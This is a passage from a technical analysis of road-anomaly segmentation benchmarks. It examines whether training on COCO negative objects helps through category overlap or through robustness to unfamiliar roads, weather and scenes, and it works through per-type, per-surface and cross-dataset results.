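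The Fishyscapes results allow a comparison between more similar losses. Blum and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ to maximize entropy on void regions. AP on Static was 27.5%, up from 15.4% using the ordinary network's entropy, but AP on Lost and Found fell from 2.9% to 1.7%. With COCO images as negatives, the same kind of loss reached 44.3% AP on the public Lost and Found images in the first SegmentMeIfYouCan results. That result came from a better segmentation network and a different set of images, but a gap of more than 40 points makes it likely that the negatives matter too. COCO had no such advantage in FPR95, at 37.7% compared with 30.6% for the void regions.

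Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the choice of negatives matters. A density score depends on how a network encodes its features. Suppose a feature follows N(0,1) among inliers. Replacing each value with its percentile loses no information, but it makes the inliers' density uniform between 0 and 1, so a density score can no longer separate extreme values from typical ones. The ratio of the negatives' density to the inliers' density, however, stays the same at each point. If the negatives follow N(4,1), their density at 3 is 0.242 and the inliers' density is 0.0044, a ratio of about 55. After the change to percentiles, the two densities are about 55 and 1.

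They conclude that choosing negatives and choosing an encoding are largely equivalent. This fits the same-network comparisons, in which a better encoder and added negatives often improved AP by similar amounts. Researchers still have to decide what counts as unusual, but negative objects let them do so with examples instead of leaving it to the features.

Synthetic negatives are another way to avoid a borrowed category list. On the hidden Lost and Found images, Wizwand lists NFlowJS at 39.4% AP, which is 8 points above the outlier head and 5 to 8 points below PEBAL, Mask2Anomaly and DenseHybrid. NFlowJS therefore reaches much of the performance of these pasted-object methods on lost cargo without training on borrowed objects. It is unclear how much of that performance comes from the synthetic negatives, because the entries use different networks and losses.

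## Results by object type and by road surface

In the appendix of the SegmentMeIfYouCan paper, Chan and colleagues split their benchmark's first results by type of anomaly and by road surface. These breakdowns can be used to roughly test two explanations for outlier exposure's lead. The lead should be largest on objects that COCO contains if it comes from category overlap, and largest on surfaces that look unlike Cityscapes if training on negatives makes a network ignore harmless changes in the road.

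Mahalanobis distance and maximized entropy are the most useful pair to compare, because both use the DeepLabv3+ architecture. The highest class probability also comes from that network, before training with COCO, so it shows roughly where maximized entropy started. These are not strict same-network comparisons, because the methods differ in both their training and the scores they compute.

### Animals, vehicles and other objects

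The first table covers RoadAnomaly21. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, in percent. Chan and colleagues left out the seven images that show both animals and vehicles.

| Method | Animals (59 images) | Vehicles (23 images) | Other objects (11 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 92.2 / 7.2 | 79.0 / 17.8 | 51.6 / 18.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 21.3 / 87.4 | 16.7 / 87.5 | 34.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest class probability | 25.2 / 75.6 | 30.2 / 71.9 | 26.1 / 57.7 |
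| Embedding density | 43.9 / 63.2 | 30.3 / 88.4 | 24.2 / 58.4 |
| Image resynthesis | 51.4 / 26.5 | 57.8 / 25.6 | 40.4 / 55.1 |

Of these five, only maximized entropy trains on negative objects. Its lead in AP points over each of the others is as follows.

| Lead over | Animals | Vehicles | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 70.9 | 62.3 | 16.7 |
| Highest class probability | 67.0 | 48.8 | 25.5 |
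| Embedding density | 48.3 | 48.7 | 27.4 |
| Image resynthesis | 40.8 | 21.2 | 11.2 |

Maximized entropy's lead is smallest on other objects against all four baselines, and against three of them it shrinks steadily from animals to vehicles to other objects. Category overlap would produce this pattern if COCO covers animals best. The comparison with the highest class probability is the most convincing, because that score does about equally well on all three groups, which left maximized entropy similar room to improve on each. Maximized entropy closed about 90% of the gap to a perfect AP on animals, 70% on vehicles and 35% on other objects.

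The lead over Mahalanobis distance is 54 points smaller on other objects than on animals, and 14 of those points come from Mahalanobis distance doing better there. Overlap with COCO can't explain those 14 points, because Mahalanobis distance never used COCO.

Component F1 gives a different order. Maximized entropy scores 41.9% on animals, 25.4% on other objects and only 16.2% on vehicles, and Chan and colleagues conclude that the vehicles are particularly hard. They may be right about outlines, since a network can easily take part of a strange vehicle for a car. (For the whole set, the breakdown already has the 28.7% of later comparisons instead of 34.5%, so Chan and colleagues probably changed the calculation while they were preparing the paper.)

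### Which test objects COCO contains

COCO's makers chose its objects partly by taste. According to *Microsoft COCO* (2014), which introduced the collection, they combined lists of common objects with things that young children named from memory, then voted on the 272 candidates and kept 91. The 2014 release has outlines for 80 of these. This selection process may be why the collection has giraffes and zebras but no traffic cones.

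The benchmark paper names only some of the 26 object types in RoadAnomaly21, and *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* names more. The next table matches these types to COCO categories, as listed in *Background-Foreground Segmentation for Interior Sensing in Automotive Industry* (2021) and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022).

| Test object | Test set and group | Counterpart in COCO |
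|---|---|---|
| Elephant, cow, horse | RoadAnomaly21, animals | yes, all three |
| Aeroplane | RoadAnomaly21, vehicles | yes |
| Boat trailer | RoadAnomaly21, vehicles | only the boat, if the trailer carries one |
| Carriage | RoadAnomaly21, vehicles | only the horses |
| Jet ski | RoadAnomaly21, vehicles | none; boat is the closest |
| Rickshaw, tractor | RoadAnomaly21, vehicles | none |
| Cone, tent, piano | RoadAnomaly21, other objects | none |
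| Stuffed toy | RoadObstacle21 | yes, as teddy bear |
| Sleigh, tree stump | RoadObstacle21 | none |

Maximized entropy's filter against Cityscapes classes leaves only aeroplanes and boats as vehicle negatives, while all ten kinds of animal stay in.

Ranking the three groups by overlap therefore gives roughly the same order as ranking them by maximized entropy's AP. But exact overlap can't easily explain an AP of 79.0% on vehicles, because most of the named vehicles have no counterpart. A rickshaw might even be harder to detect after this training, because the network keeps learning that bicycles and motorcycles are normal. The network probably learned to detect more than the classes on COCO's list, though it may have learned animals best.

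*Segment Me If You Can*, a set of slides on the benchmark by Chan, Lis and colleagues, shows a carriage whose anomaly label includes the horses. If the breakdown counts such images as vehicles, part of the vehicle score comes from horses, which are in COCO. If it counts them among the seven mixed images, they don't affect the vehicle score.

The network may also have seen objects that have no COCO category. COCO has outlines only for its chosen categories, so a tent or a cone could appear unlabelled in the background of a photograph.

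### How far eleven images can be trusted

The evidence for overlap depends heavily on the other objects, which appear in only eleven images, so one large object can determine the AP. The average anomaly in RoadAnomaly21 covers 4.1% of its image, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. If ten images had anomalies covering 4% each and the eleventh had a tent covering 35%, the tent would account for nearly half of the anomalous pixels. The images also come in two sizes, the larger with 2.3 times as many pixels.

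Object size also affects difficulty. Chan and colleagues sorted the anomalies into eight size groups and found that methods outline large ones better and miss more of the small ones completely. They don't report sizes separately for animals, vehicles and other objects, so a cone may score badly because it is small rather than because COCO lacks cones. RWTH Aachen's object-by-object labels, which include objects as small as 10 pixels, could be used to separate the effect of size from that of type.

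Rarity of anomalous pixels also lowers AP by itself, as it does on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. The benchmark paper doesn't give the anomalous share for each group, but the scores of one weak method allow a rough estimate. The ensemble, which measures disagreement between several networks, is close to random on RoadAnomaly21, with an FPR95 of 91.1%. Its AP is 17.7% on the whole set, where random scoring would give 14.4%. By group, its AP is 16.7% on animals, 18.8% on vehicles and 10.4% on other objects. If its small advantage over chance is the same in every group, anomalies cover about 14% of the scored pixels in the animal images but only 8% or 9% in the images of other objects.

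That difference would account for part of the drop. For example, a detector that finds 80% of anomalous pixels and wrongly flags 3% of normal ones has a precision of 81% when anomalies cover 14% of the pixels, and 71% when they cover 8.5%. Maximized entropy's AP falls by 41 points between the two groups, so the smaller share of anomalous pixels is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

A more serious doubt is that embedding density, which never trained on COCO, also does much worse on other objects than on animals. Its AP falls from 43.9% to 24.2%, a relative loss of 45%, compared with 44% for maximized entropy, which trained with animal negatives. Image resynthesis loses only 21%, so the comparison depends on the baseline, but a large drop can clearly occur without category overlap.

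FPR95 is also evidence against a strong version of the overlap explanation. Maximized entropy has an FPR95 of 18.3% on other objects, almost the same as on vehicles, while the next best method has 55.1%. A network that failed to respond to cones, tents or pianos would score many of their pixels as low as ordinary road, so its FPR95 would be very high. Maximized entropy's low AP on this group must therefore come largely from normal pixels with high scores, from the rarity of the anomalies, or from both.

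Backgrounds may also differ between the groups. Cones are common on city streets, while elephants and cows are more likely on country roads. Shoeb and colleagues point out that the older RoadAnomaly set differs strongly from Cityscapes in camera height and viewpoint, and RoadAnomaly21 extends that set. If the scenes with other objects look more like Cityscapes, this would explain why Mahalanobis distance does better on them and why its gap to maximized entropy narrows.

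### Lost cargo before and after training

The original paper on maximized entropy contains another breakdown by type, with the advantage that the network and the score stay the same. Chan and colleagues compared the entropy of one network before and after training on COCO, using the original LostAndFound test set. They sorted its objects into four groups:

- crates of different shapes and colours;
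- "emotional hazards" such as a toy car, a ball or a dog;
- "random hazards" such as a bumper, a pallet, a pylon or a tyre;
- children, some of them with toys.

At a fixed entropy threshold, the trained network missed clearly fewer objects in all four groups. COCO has balls and dogs, but no crates, bumpers, pallets or tyres. The improvement on children is especially hard to attribute to overlap with COCO, because the filter removed every image with a person in it.

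The fixed threshold makes the improvement look larger than it is. At the strictest setting, 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, training cut misses from 1,511 to 879 but increased false alarms from 10 to 135. Comparing settings with similar numbers of misses is fairer. The untrained network at 0.5 missed 662 objects and raised 809 false alarms, while the trained network at 0.6 missed 613 objects and raised 327 false alarms, 60% fewer.

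After training, the median entropy of object pixels rose from 0.29 to 0.59, while that of road pixels fell from 0.02 to 0.01. Chan and colleagues describe the road as looking "cleaner" in the resulting maps. This fits the idea that negatives help a network ignore normal road, but the streets in LostAndFound resemble those in Cityscapes, so the result doesn't show what happens on gravel or snow.

The content of the negatives still matters. Chan and colleagues repeated the training with the void regions of Cityscapes instead of COCO. The network became better at finding unlabelled objects in Cityscapes, but its AP on LostAndFound fell from 46% to 17%, whereas training on COCO had raised it to 76%. Many normal pixels also had high entropy. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in the void regions. A network can therefore learn too narrowly from its negatives, and the same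 could happen to a lesser degree with COCO, which contains many animals.

Newer datasets could allow a more direct test of this. *DriveOSS* (2026), a 3D driving dataset, sorts its unknown objects into groups such as containers and packaging (cardboard boxes, foam blocks, garbage bags) and roadside debris (wooden boards, fallen signs). Apart from the signs, none of these examples has a COCO category, so separate scores for each group would show how well training on COCO carries over to such objects.

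### Seven road surfaces

The benchmark paper divides the 327 RoadObstacle21 images by road surface. The next table gives AP in percent and the lead of maximized entropy in points, starting with the surface where the lead over Mahalanobis distance is smallest.

| Surface | Images | Maximized entropy | Mahalanobis distance | Highest class probability | Lead over Mahalanobis | Lead over highest probability |
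|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 | 64.3 | 61.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 59.5 |
| Grey asphalt | 66 | 94.8 | 84.7 | 43.4 | 10.1 | 51.4 |
| Brick | 39 | 93.9 | 83.6 | 32.7 | 10.3 | 61.2 |
| Wet road reflecting the sun | 72 | 43.2 | 13.9 | 2.1 | 29.3 | 41.1 |
| Gravel | 33 | 98.6 | 65.8 | 39.5 | 32.8 | 59.1 |
| Dark asphalt after rain, with leaves | 47 | 96.9 | 46.7 | 69.3 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Cracked road surrounded by snow | 40 | 77.1 | 25.9 | 11.7 | 51.2 | 65.4 |

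The lead over Mahalanobis distance is small on motorway, grey asphalt and brick, and large on the other four surfaces. On the motorway, Mahalanobis distance has a slightly higher component F1 (35.6% against 35.1%). The small lead on brick is somewhat surprising, although Cityscapes comes from European cities, where paved streets are common. The other results are what one would expect if density scores mistake unfamiliar road for anomalies. Chan and colleagues mention cracks, leaves, gravel and wet surfaces as likely causes of false alarms.

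Maximized entropy's lead over the highest class probability does not follow the same pattern. It is 51 to 61 points on the three surfaces where Mahalanobis distance does well, and 28 to 65 points on the other four. If negatives helped mainly by teaching the network to ignore strange surfaces, the lead should be larger there, but on average it is slightly smaller. Maximized entropy thus improves on its starting point almost everywhere, and its small lead over Mahalanobis distance on ordinary asphalt mostly reflects how well a density score works there.

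The decline from animals to vehicles to other objects appears with both baselines from this network, but the dependence on road surface appears only with the density score.

Maximized entropy still works well on the surface with leaves, where its AP is 96.9%. The wet road in sunlight is hard for every method. SynBoost has an AP of 43.1% there, about the same as maximized entropy, and road inpainting has 29.4%.

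These scores are also evidence against exact overlap. RoadObstacle21 includes sleighs and tree stumps, which have no COCO counterpart, yet maximized entropy has an AP above 93% on four of the seven surfaces. It could not score that high if it missed most such objects, unless they were rare on those surfaces. The benchmark paper doesn't report separate scores for sleighs or stumps. It also doesn't list which objects lay on which road, so the differences in score between surfaces may partly be due to differences between objects.

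### One threshold for every road

The surface scores look much better for Mahalanobis distance than its result on the full test set. Weighting each surface by its number of images gives

$$\frac{40(25.9)+47(46.7)+33(65.8)+66(84.7)+30(61.2)+72(13.9)+39(83.6)}{327}=52.3.$$

The same calculation gives 79.1% for maximized entropy, a lead of 27 points over Mahalanobis distance. When the benchmark pools all the pixels, maximized entropy scores 85.1% and Mahalanobis distance 20.9%, a lead of 64 points. Ranking the pixels separately for each surface removes more than half of the official lead.

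Pooling lowers AP when scores shift between scenes, and because obstacles are so rare, even a small shift can lower it a lot. Suppose a grey road and a cracked road each have 10,000 road pixels and 30 obstacle pixels, and on each road the obstacle pixels score higher than all the road pixels. AP is then 100% on each road. Now suppose that scores are generally higher on the cracked road, so that 1 in 100 of its road pixels scores higher than the obstacles on the grey road. The pooled ranking starts with the cracked road's 30 obstacle pixels, followed by 100 of its road pixels and then the grey road's 30 obstacle pixels. The pooled AP is about 65%.

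In this example, no single threshold works well for both roads. A threshold low enough to catch the obstacles on the grey road also flags the 100 harmless pixels on the cracked road. If the threshold is raised enough to avoid all false alarms, the detector misses every obstacle on the grey road.

The next table repeats the averaging for other methods in the benchmark.

| Method | Average over surfaces | Pooled AP | Change |
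|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 52.3 | 20.9 | −31.4 |
| ODIN | 41.4 | 21.2 | −20.2 |
| Road inpainting | 66.7 | 52.6 | −14.1 |
| Highest class probability | 28.9 | 15.7 | −13.2 |
| Void classifier | 21.0 | 9.2 | −11.8 |
| Image resynthesis | 44.3 | 37.2 | −7.1 |
| Embedding density | 3.7 | 0.8 | −2.9 |
| SynBoost | 68.5 | 70.3 | +1.8 |
| Maximized entropy | 79.1 | 85.1 | +6.0 |

Mahalanobis distance loses the most from pooling road surfaces, and the only two methods that gain from it are both trained on outliers. The void classifier is also trained on outliers but loses 12 points, so such training doesn't guarantee scores that are comparable across surfaces. Embedding density loses little only because its AP is already low. It is under 4% on every surface except brick, so the method fails even when the road surface stays the same.

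Averaged and pooled AP are not strictly comparable. The average gives each image the same weight, while pooled AP gives more weight to surfaces with more obstacle pixels, and therefore to large or nearby obstacles. AP also depends on how rare the anomalies are, which can differ between surfaces. Maximized entropy may have the higher pooled score only because the surfaces where it does well contain more of the obstacle pixels.

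Different weights alone probably can't explain the whole change, though. Any weighting of the seven surfaces that gives maximized entropy its pooled score of 85.1 would give Mahalanobis distance at least 34.3, which is 13 points above its actual pooled score. This is a rough check, since pooled AP need not equal a weighted average even when scores are comparable across roads, but it suggests that score shifts between roads cause part of the density method's loss.

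Averaging the object groups of RoadAnomaly21 in the same way changes little. Mahalanobis distance gets 21.8 and maximized entropy 84.1, a lead of 62 points compared with 65 for the pooled scores. This is not evidence against scores shifting from scene to scene, because every image in RoadAnomaly21 shows a different place, so even the animal group combines 59 scenes in one ranking.

The pooled score is the more relevant of the two for a car that crosses many surfaces with one fixed threshold, but it understates how well density features separate obstacles from the road beneath them. A method that adjusted its scores to the current road might recover part of the difference without using negative objects.

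### Night and snow

Chan and colleagues also report AP for the night and snowstorm images, which they exclude from the main results. At night, maximized entropy scores 41.0% and Mahalanobis distance 14.2%. In the snowstorm, where the road surface is probably the least familiar, the scores are 30.5% and 21.2%, so maximized entropy's lead shrinks from about 27 points to 9. Road inpainting beats both methods in both conditions, with 51.2% at night and 55.3% in snow.

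Training on COCO objects evidently doesn't prepare a network for every change in the road. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, the paper that introduced road inpainting, reports that snowflakes in the air can cause false alarms and that a water drop on the lens can hide part of the scene. Adding noise and blurring the input, a remedy for domain shift, improved the method in daylight but made it worse in snowfall.

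## Results on other road datasets

Developers have tuned their methods around SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes for years, so a method's lead on these benchmarks may partly reflect familiarity with their images. Two datasets from India contain photographs from outside the benchmarks. Two other tests reuse the benchmark images but change the labels or the weather.

### Indian streets

*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) introduced ISSU, the dataset on which SAFe did well on road obstacles but poorly on whole scenes. The researchers took images from three existing collections of Indian driving scenes and labelled them with the 19 Cityscapes classes and an anomaly class. The 3,436 training images contain only known objects, while all 980 main test images contain anomalies. A second test set has 1,140 labelled frames from 103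 dashcam clips, recorded with a cheaper camera.

The anomalies are things that drivers in India encounter, including tyres, bins, water tanks, building material, barricades, traffic cones, heaps of sand or stones, rope, deep potholes, animals and fruit from roadside stalls. Only the animals and some of the fruit have counterparts in COCO, so the overlap looks smaller than in RoadAnomaly21, though there is no count of objects by type to confirm this. Objects more than two metres from the road count as void, as do common sights such as auto-rickshaws.

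The scenes differ from Cityscapes mainly in what surrounds the road. They are crowded with traffic and stalls, the road often has no clear edge, and 13% of the main test images show rain, fog or poor light. According to Laskar and colleagues, the road surface looks much as it does in Europe.

Each method was trained once on the Indian images and once on Cityscapes, and both trained models were tested on the same Indian test images. Each cell in the table gives AP, then FPR95, in percent. The PEBAL results are for a version adapted to RbA's mask transformer.

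| Method | Negatives | Whole scene, trained on India | Whole scene, trained on Cityscapes | Road only, trained on India | Road only, trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | no | 20.3 / 39.4 | 11.4 / 73.7 | 93.1 / 4.3 | 92.3 / 5.1 |
| RbA | no | 75.7 / 73.4 | 43.3 / 97.3 | 92.7 / 77.5 | 62.4 / 99.1 |
| RbA | yes | 79.1 / 3.9 | 56.4 / 80.7 | 95.8 / 1.7 | 76.1 / 68.9 |
| EAM | no | 77.1 / 5.9 | 51.5 / 96.3 | 94.5 / 2.2 | 58.0 / 93.8 |
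| EAM | yes | 76.8 / 4.2 | 54.5 / 95.4 | 95.6 / 1.6 | 61.4 / 93.4 |
| PEBAL | no | 69.9 / 9.2 | 38.8 / 96.6 | 92.3 / 3.4 | 62.9 / 98.1 |
| PEBAL | yes | 64.5 / 4.4 | 48.3 / 64.9 | 92.5 / 1.9 | 73.6 / 40.8 |
| UNO | yes | 71.4 / 3.0 | 55.5 / 93.0 | 94.0 / 1.2 | 66.3 / 90.8 |
| Mask2Anomaly | yes | 32.0 / 66.9 | 37.5 / 79.8 | 48.9 / 78.5 | 63.3 / 45.8 |

On whole scenes, the mask transformers have much higher AP than PixOOD, but negative objects explain little of the gap. When trained on Cityscapes, RbA leads PixOOD by 32 points without negatives, and negatives add another 13. When trained on the Indian images, it leads by 55 points without negatives, and they add 3. Laskar and colleagues attribute PixOOD's poor result to its scoring of pixels one by one. It has no built-in representation of objects, so it flags scattered pixels across a cluttered street with high confidence.

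On the road alone, the ranking depends on the training images. With Indian training data, nearly all the methods have an AP above 92%. With Cityscapes training data, AP falls by less than a point for PixOOD, but by 30 points for RbA without negatives and 37 for EAM without negatives. Every method trained on negatives is then at least 16 points below PixOOD. Even the older JSRNet and DaCUP, which also use no negatives, reach 80.7% and 86.0%, higher than every mask transformer.

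This is almost the reverse of the RoadObstacle21 leaderboard. It also contradicts the expectation that density scores worsen most in unfamiliar places, perhaps because the road surfaces are similar. However, the methods use different encoders, so PixOOD's stability may come more from its features than from its score. PixOOD uses a large DINOv2 transformer, RbA uses Swin-B, and EAM and UNO use the larger Swin-L.

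### How much the negatives add when the scene changes

The results include RbA, EAM and PEBAL with and without negatives, which extends the same-network comparisons to new images. When the inlier training data comes from India, negatives change AP on whole scenes by +3.4 points for RbA, −0.3 for EAM and −5.4 for PEBAL. When it comes from Cityscapes, the changes are +13.1, +3.0 and +9.5 points. The test photographs are the same, so the objects and their overlap with COCO are too. The larger gains after Cityscapes training must therefore have to do with how unfamiliar the scenes are to the network, which supports the idea that negatives help a network ignore harmless changes.

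AP on the road alone follows a similar pattern, but the networks trained on Indian images have little room to improve on this measure. For RbA, negatives close 43% of the gap to a perfect AP after training on Indian images and 37% after training on Cityscapes.

Component F1 on the road shows the opposite pattern. After Indian training, negatives raise it by 7 to 9 points for all three methods. After Cityscapes training, they lower it from 25.6% to 17.5% for RbA and from 25.6% to 19.0% for PEBAL, while EAM's stays at about 36%. RbA's flagged regions also contain more normal road with negatives than without them. In an unfamiliar country, then, negatives improved the overall ranking of pixels but did not make the detected regions more reliable.

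### Objects that remain undetected

Most of the mask transformers trained on Cityscapes have an FPR95 of 80% or more on whole scenes. To find out why, Laskar and colleagues lowered RbA's threshold until it detected 95% of the anomalous pixels. The resulting maps flagged most of the image but still missed all or part of some objects, because the network had given these objects lower anomaly scores than ordinary buildings, cars and road. This failure is expected when the network includes an unknown object in the mask of a known class.

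A few such objects can change FPR95 greatly. With Indian training data and no negatives, RbA detects 93.6% of the anomalous pixels while flagging 5% of the normal ones. To detect 95%, it has to flag 73.4% of the normal pixels, so its FPR95 is 73.4%. Adding negatives raises detection at the 5% setting by only 2.3 points, to 95.9%, but because this is above 95%, FPR95 falls to 3.9%.

Negatives are less effective against these misses when the network has trained on Cityscapes. RbA with negatives and UNO both detect about 79% of the anomalous pixels at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Beyond about 80%, lowering the threshold detects almost no more of them until most of the image is flagged. PixOOD has a lower FPR95, but on whole scenes it detects only 33% at the same false-alarm rate, so it isn't the better detector there. All three methods miss too many anomalous pixels for a driver-assistance system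 to use.

Which method does better also depends on object size. With Indian training data, PixOOD has a component F1 of 43.6% on small anomalies, compared with 32.7% for RbA with negatives, but on very large anomalies it has 20.3%, compared with 69.9% for RbA. PixOOD's lead over RbA on small anomalies contradicts the expectation that coarse features hurt density scores on small objects, though UNO does better than both, with 51.1%. The breakdown by size must treat false alarms leniently, because PixOOD's component F1 over all sizes is only 1.9%.

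Poor light hurts PixOOD more than the mask transformers. With Indian training data, PixOOD's AP on whole scenes is 34.2% by day and 5.6% in poor light or bad weather. The average weighted by number of images is 30.4%, but the pooled AP is only 20.3%. For RbA without negatives, the weighted average is 75.8% and the pooled AP is 75.7%. PixOOD's scores therefore seem to shift between lighting conditions, much as Mahalanobis distance shifted between road surfaces, while RbA's remain comparable even without negatives.

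The dashcam frames also come from a different camera. After Cityscapes training, PixOOD still has an AP of 84.3% on the road, while UNO, the best mask transformer, drops to 49.1%. On whole scenes the mask transformers stay ahead, with 37.2% for UNO and 4.8% for PixOOD. After training on Indian data, negatives lower EAM's AP on whole scenes from 45.2% to 38.7% and PEBAL's from 32.4% to 23.6%, but they improve PEBAL's FPR95 from 92.6% to 24.7%.

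### Scoring each object separately

The OoDIS benchmark from RWTH Aachen reuses 787 images from earlier datasets, including SegmentMeIfYouCan's night and snow pictures, so its roads and object types are no further from Cityscapes or COCO than theirs. Animals probably count for more in the scores, because OoDIS labels every sheep in a flock as a separate object. The number of labelled anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 rises from 262 to 739.

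AP here is calculated over objects instead of pixels. A predicted object is correct if its overlap with a labelled object exceeds a cut-off. The published AP is an average over cut-offs from 50% to 95%. The first comparison covered three methods.

| Method | Negatives | Uses SAM | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | yes | yes | 27.1 | 11.4 | 27.2 |
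| Mask2Anomaly | yes | no | 11.7 | 4.8 | 17.2 |
| U3HS | no | no | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

UGainS prompts SAM with points from the areas that RbA flags to get object outlines. U3HS, the only method trained without negatives, groups uncertain pixels by similarity. It often detects the anomalies but can't outline them, so its near-zero scores mostly reflect poor masks. UGainS's advantage over Mask2Anomaly comes from objects smaller than 1,000 pixels, where its AP is 8.5%, compared with 1.3% for Mask2Anomaly. On objects larger than 10,000 pixels, Mask2Anomaly has the higher AP, at 32.2% compared with 17.4%.

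The earlier OoDIS results included no feature density score, so methods trained with negatives led by default. SAFe later took the lead without negatives, but it used SAM3. SAFe and UGainS both depend on a general segmentation model, which probably matters more for separating objects than the choice between density and negatives.

OoDIS also has a version that scores boxes instead of outlines, on which UGainS reaches only 8.1% on RoadObstacle21. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) reports 48.5% on the same test for ZS-OVOD, presumably a detector that finds objects from text descriptions without further training. Such detectors learn from large numbers of named objects, so this is probably another case of hidden exposure. The paper's own training images each contain at most three synthetic outliers, which prepares a model poorly for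 the flocks of sheep in RoadAnomaly21.

### The same objects in fog

*ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) applies synthetic fog, a colour shift and blur, each with a probability of 50%, to the 30 public images of Fishyscapes Static. About one image in eight should therefore stay unchanged. The objects and the Cityscapes streets are the same as before, and the category overlap with COCO is still complete.

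The next table gives scores before and after the corruption. All four methods use the same network design. They form two pairs, and the methods in each pair use the same anomaly score, but only the second is trained on negatives.

| Method | Negatives | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | no | 26.8 → 14.3 | 23.3 → 100 |
| Maximized entropy | yes | 72.9 → 52.3 | 13.6 → 100 |
| Free energy | no | 41.7 → 22.4 | 17.8 → 89.9 |
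| PEBAL | yes | 92.1 → 57.0 | 1.5 → 97.2 |

Training with negatives still gives much higher AP, although the gain shrinks from 46 to 38 points for entropy and from 50 to 35 for free energy. The advantage in FPR95 disappears, with all four methods at about 90% or more. Evidently, a detector can perform poorly when the rest of the picture changes, even if the object types are familiar. The experiment doesn't include a feature density score, so it can't show whether one would have performed better.

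Fog causes nearly all of the drop in PEBAL's AP. With fog alone, AP is 1.6%, about what random scoring would give, compared with 81.9% with only the colour shift and 89.5% with only the blur. The mixed corruptions also reduce mean intersection over union on the known classes from 87.5% to 58.8%.

ATTA, the remedy that Gao and colleagues propose, adapts the network to each test image. Many networks rescale their internal features using averages and variances from the training images. ATTA first estimates the probability $p$ that a picture comes from an unfamiliar domain, and then replaces the stored average $\mu^{tr}$ in each such layer with

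$$\hat\mu=p\,\mu(x)+(1-p)\,\mu^{tr},$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the average in the picture itself. It treats the variances the same way. It then sorts pixels into likely inliers and likely outliers, and takes one training step on the last block of the network to make both groups more distinct.

With this correction, PEBAL's AP in fog rises from 1.6% to 80.0%. Gao and colleagues chose ATTA's settings on the corrupted images, so the 80.0% may be inflated. But AP also rises from 5.0% to 76.5% on the hidden RoadObstacle21 images. PEBAL's older features therefore seem to contain much of the information needed to find obstacles on unfamiliar roads, even though the unadapted network can't use it.

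If negatives helped mainly by making networks robust to changed scenes, then ATTA, which corrects for the change, should narrow the gap between networks trained with and without them. On RoadAnomaly, however, ATTA raises free energy (without negatives) from 19.5% to 25.3% and PEBAL (with them) from 45.1% to 59.1%, so the gap grows from 26 to 34 points. Negatives must also help in some other way, such as by improving recognition of objects. The comparison is somewhat biased against the network trained without negatives, because ATTA learns from the network's own predictions and so helps less when they are poor to begin with.

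### Small obstacles in poor light

The LiDAR-guided Small Obstacle dataset is the hardest of the four for a camera alone. It contains 491 test images from two scenes in India, with six types of obstacle. An average obstacle covers 0.03% of the image, about a third of the average in RoadObstacle21. The dataset is meant to test cameras together with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Its makers deliberately chose conditions that are difficult for the camera, such as low light.

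Chan and colleagues tested their first set of methods, including maximized entropy, Mahalanobis distance and embedding density, on these images, and all of them did poorly. The images differ greatly from Cityscapes in country and lighting, and the objects are tiny, so the failure can't be attributed to either the negatives or the density scores. Even if the methods had detected the objects, six object types would be too few for a useful test of overlap with COCO.
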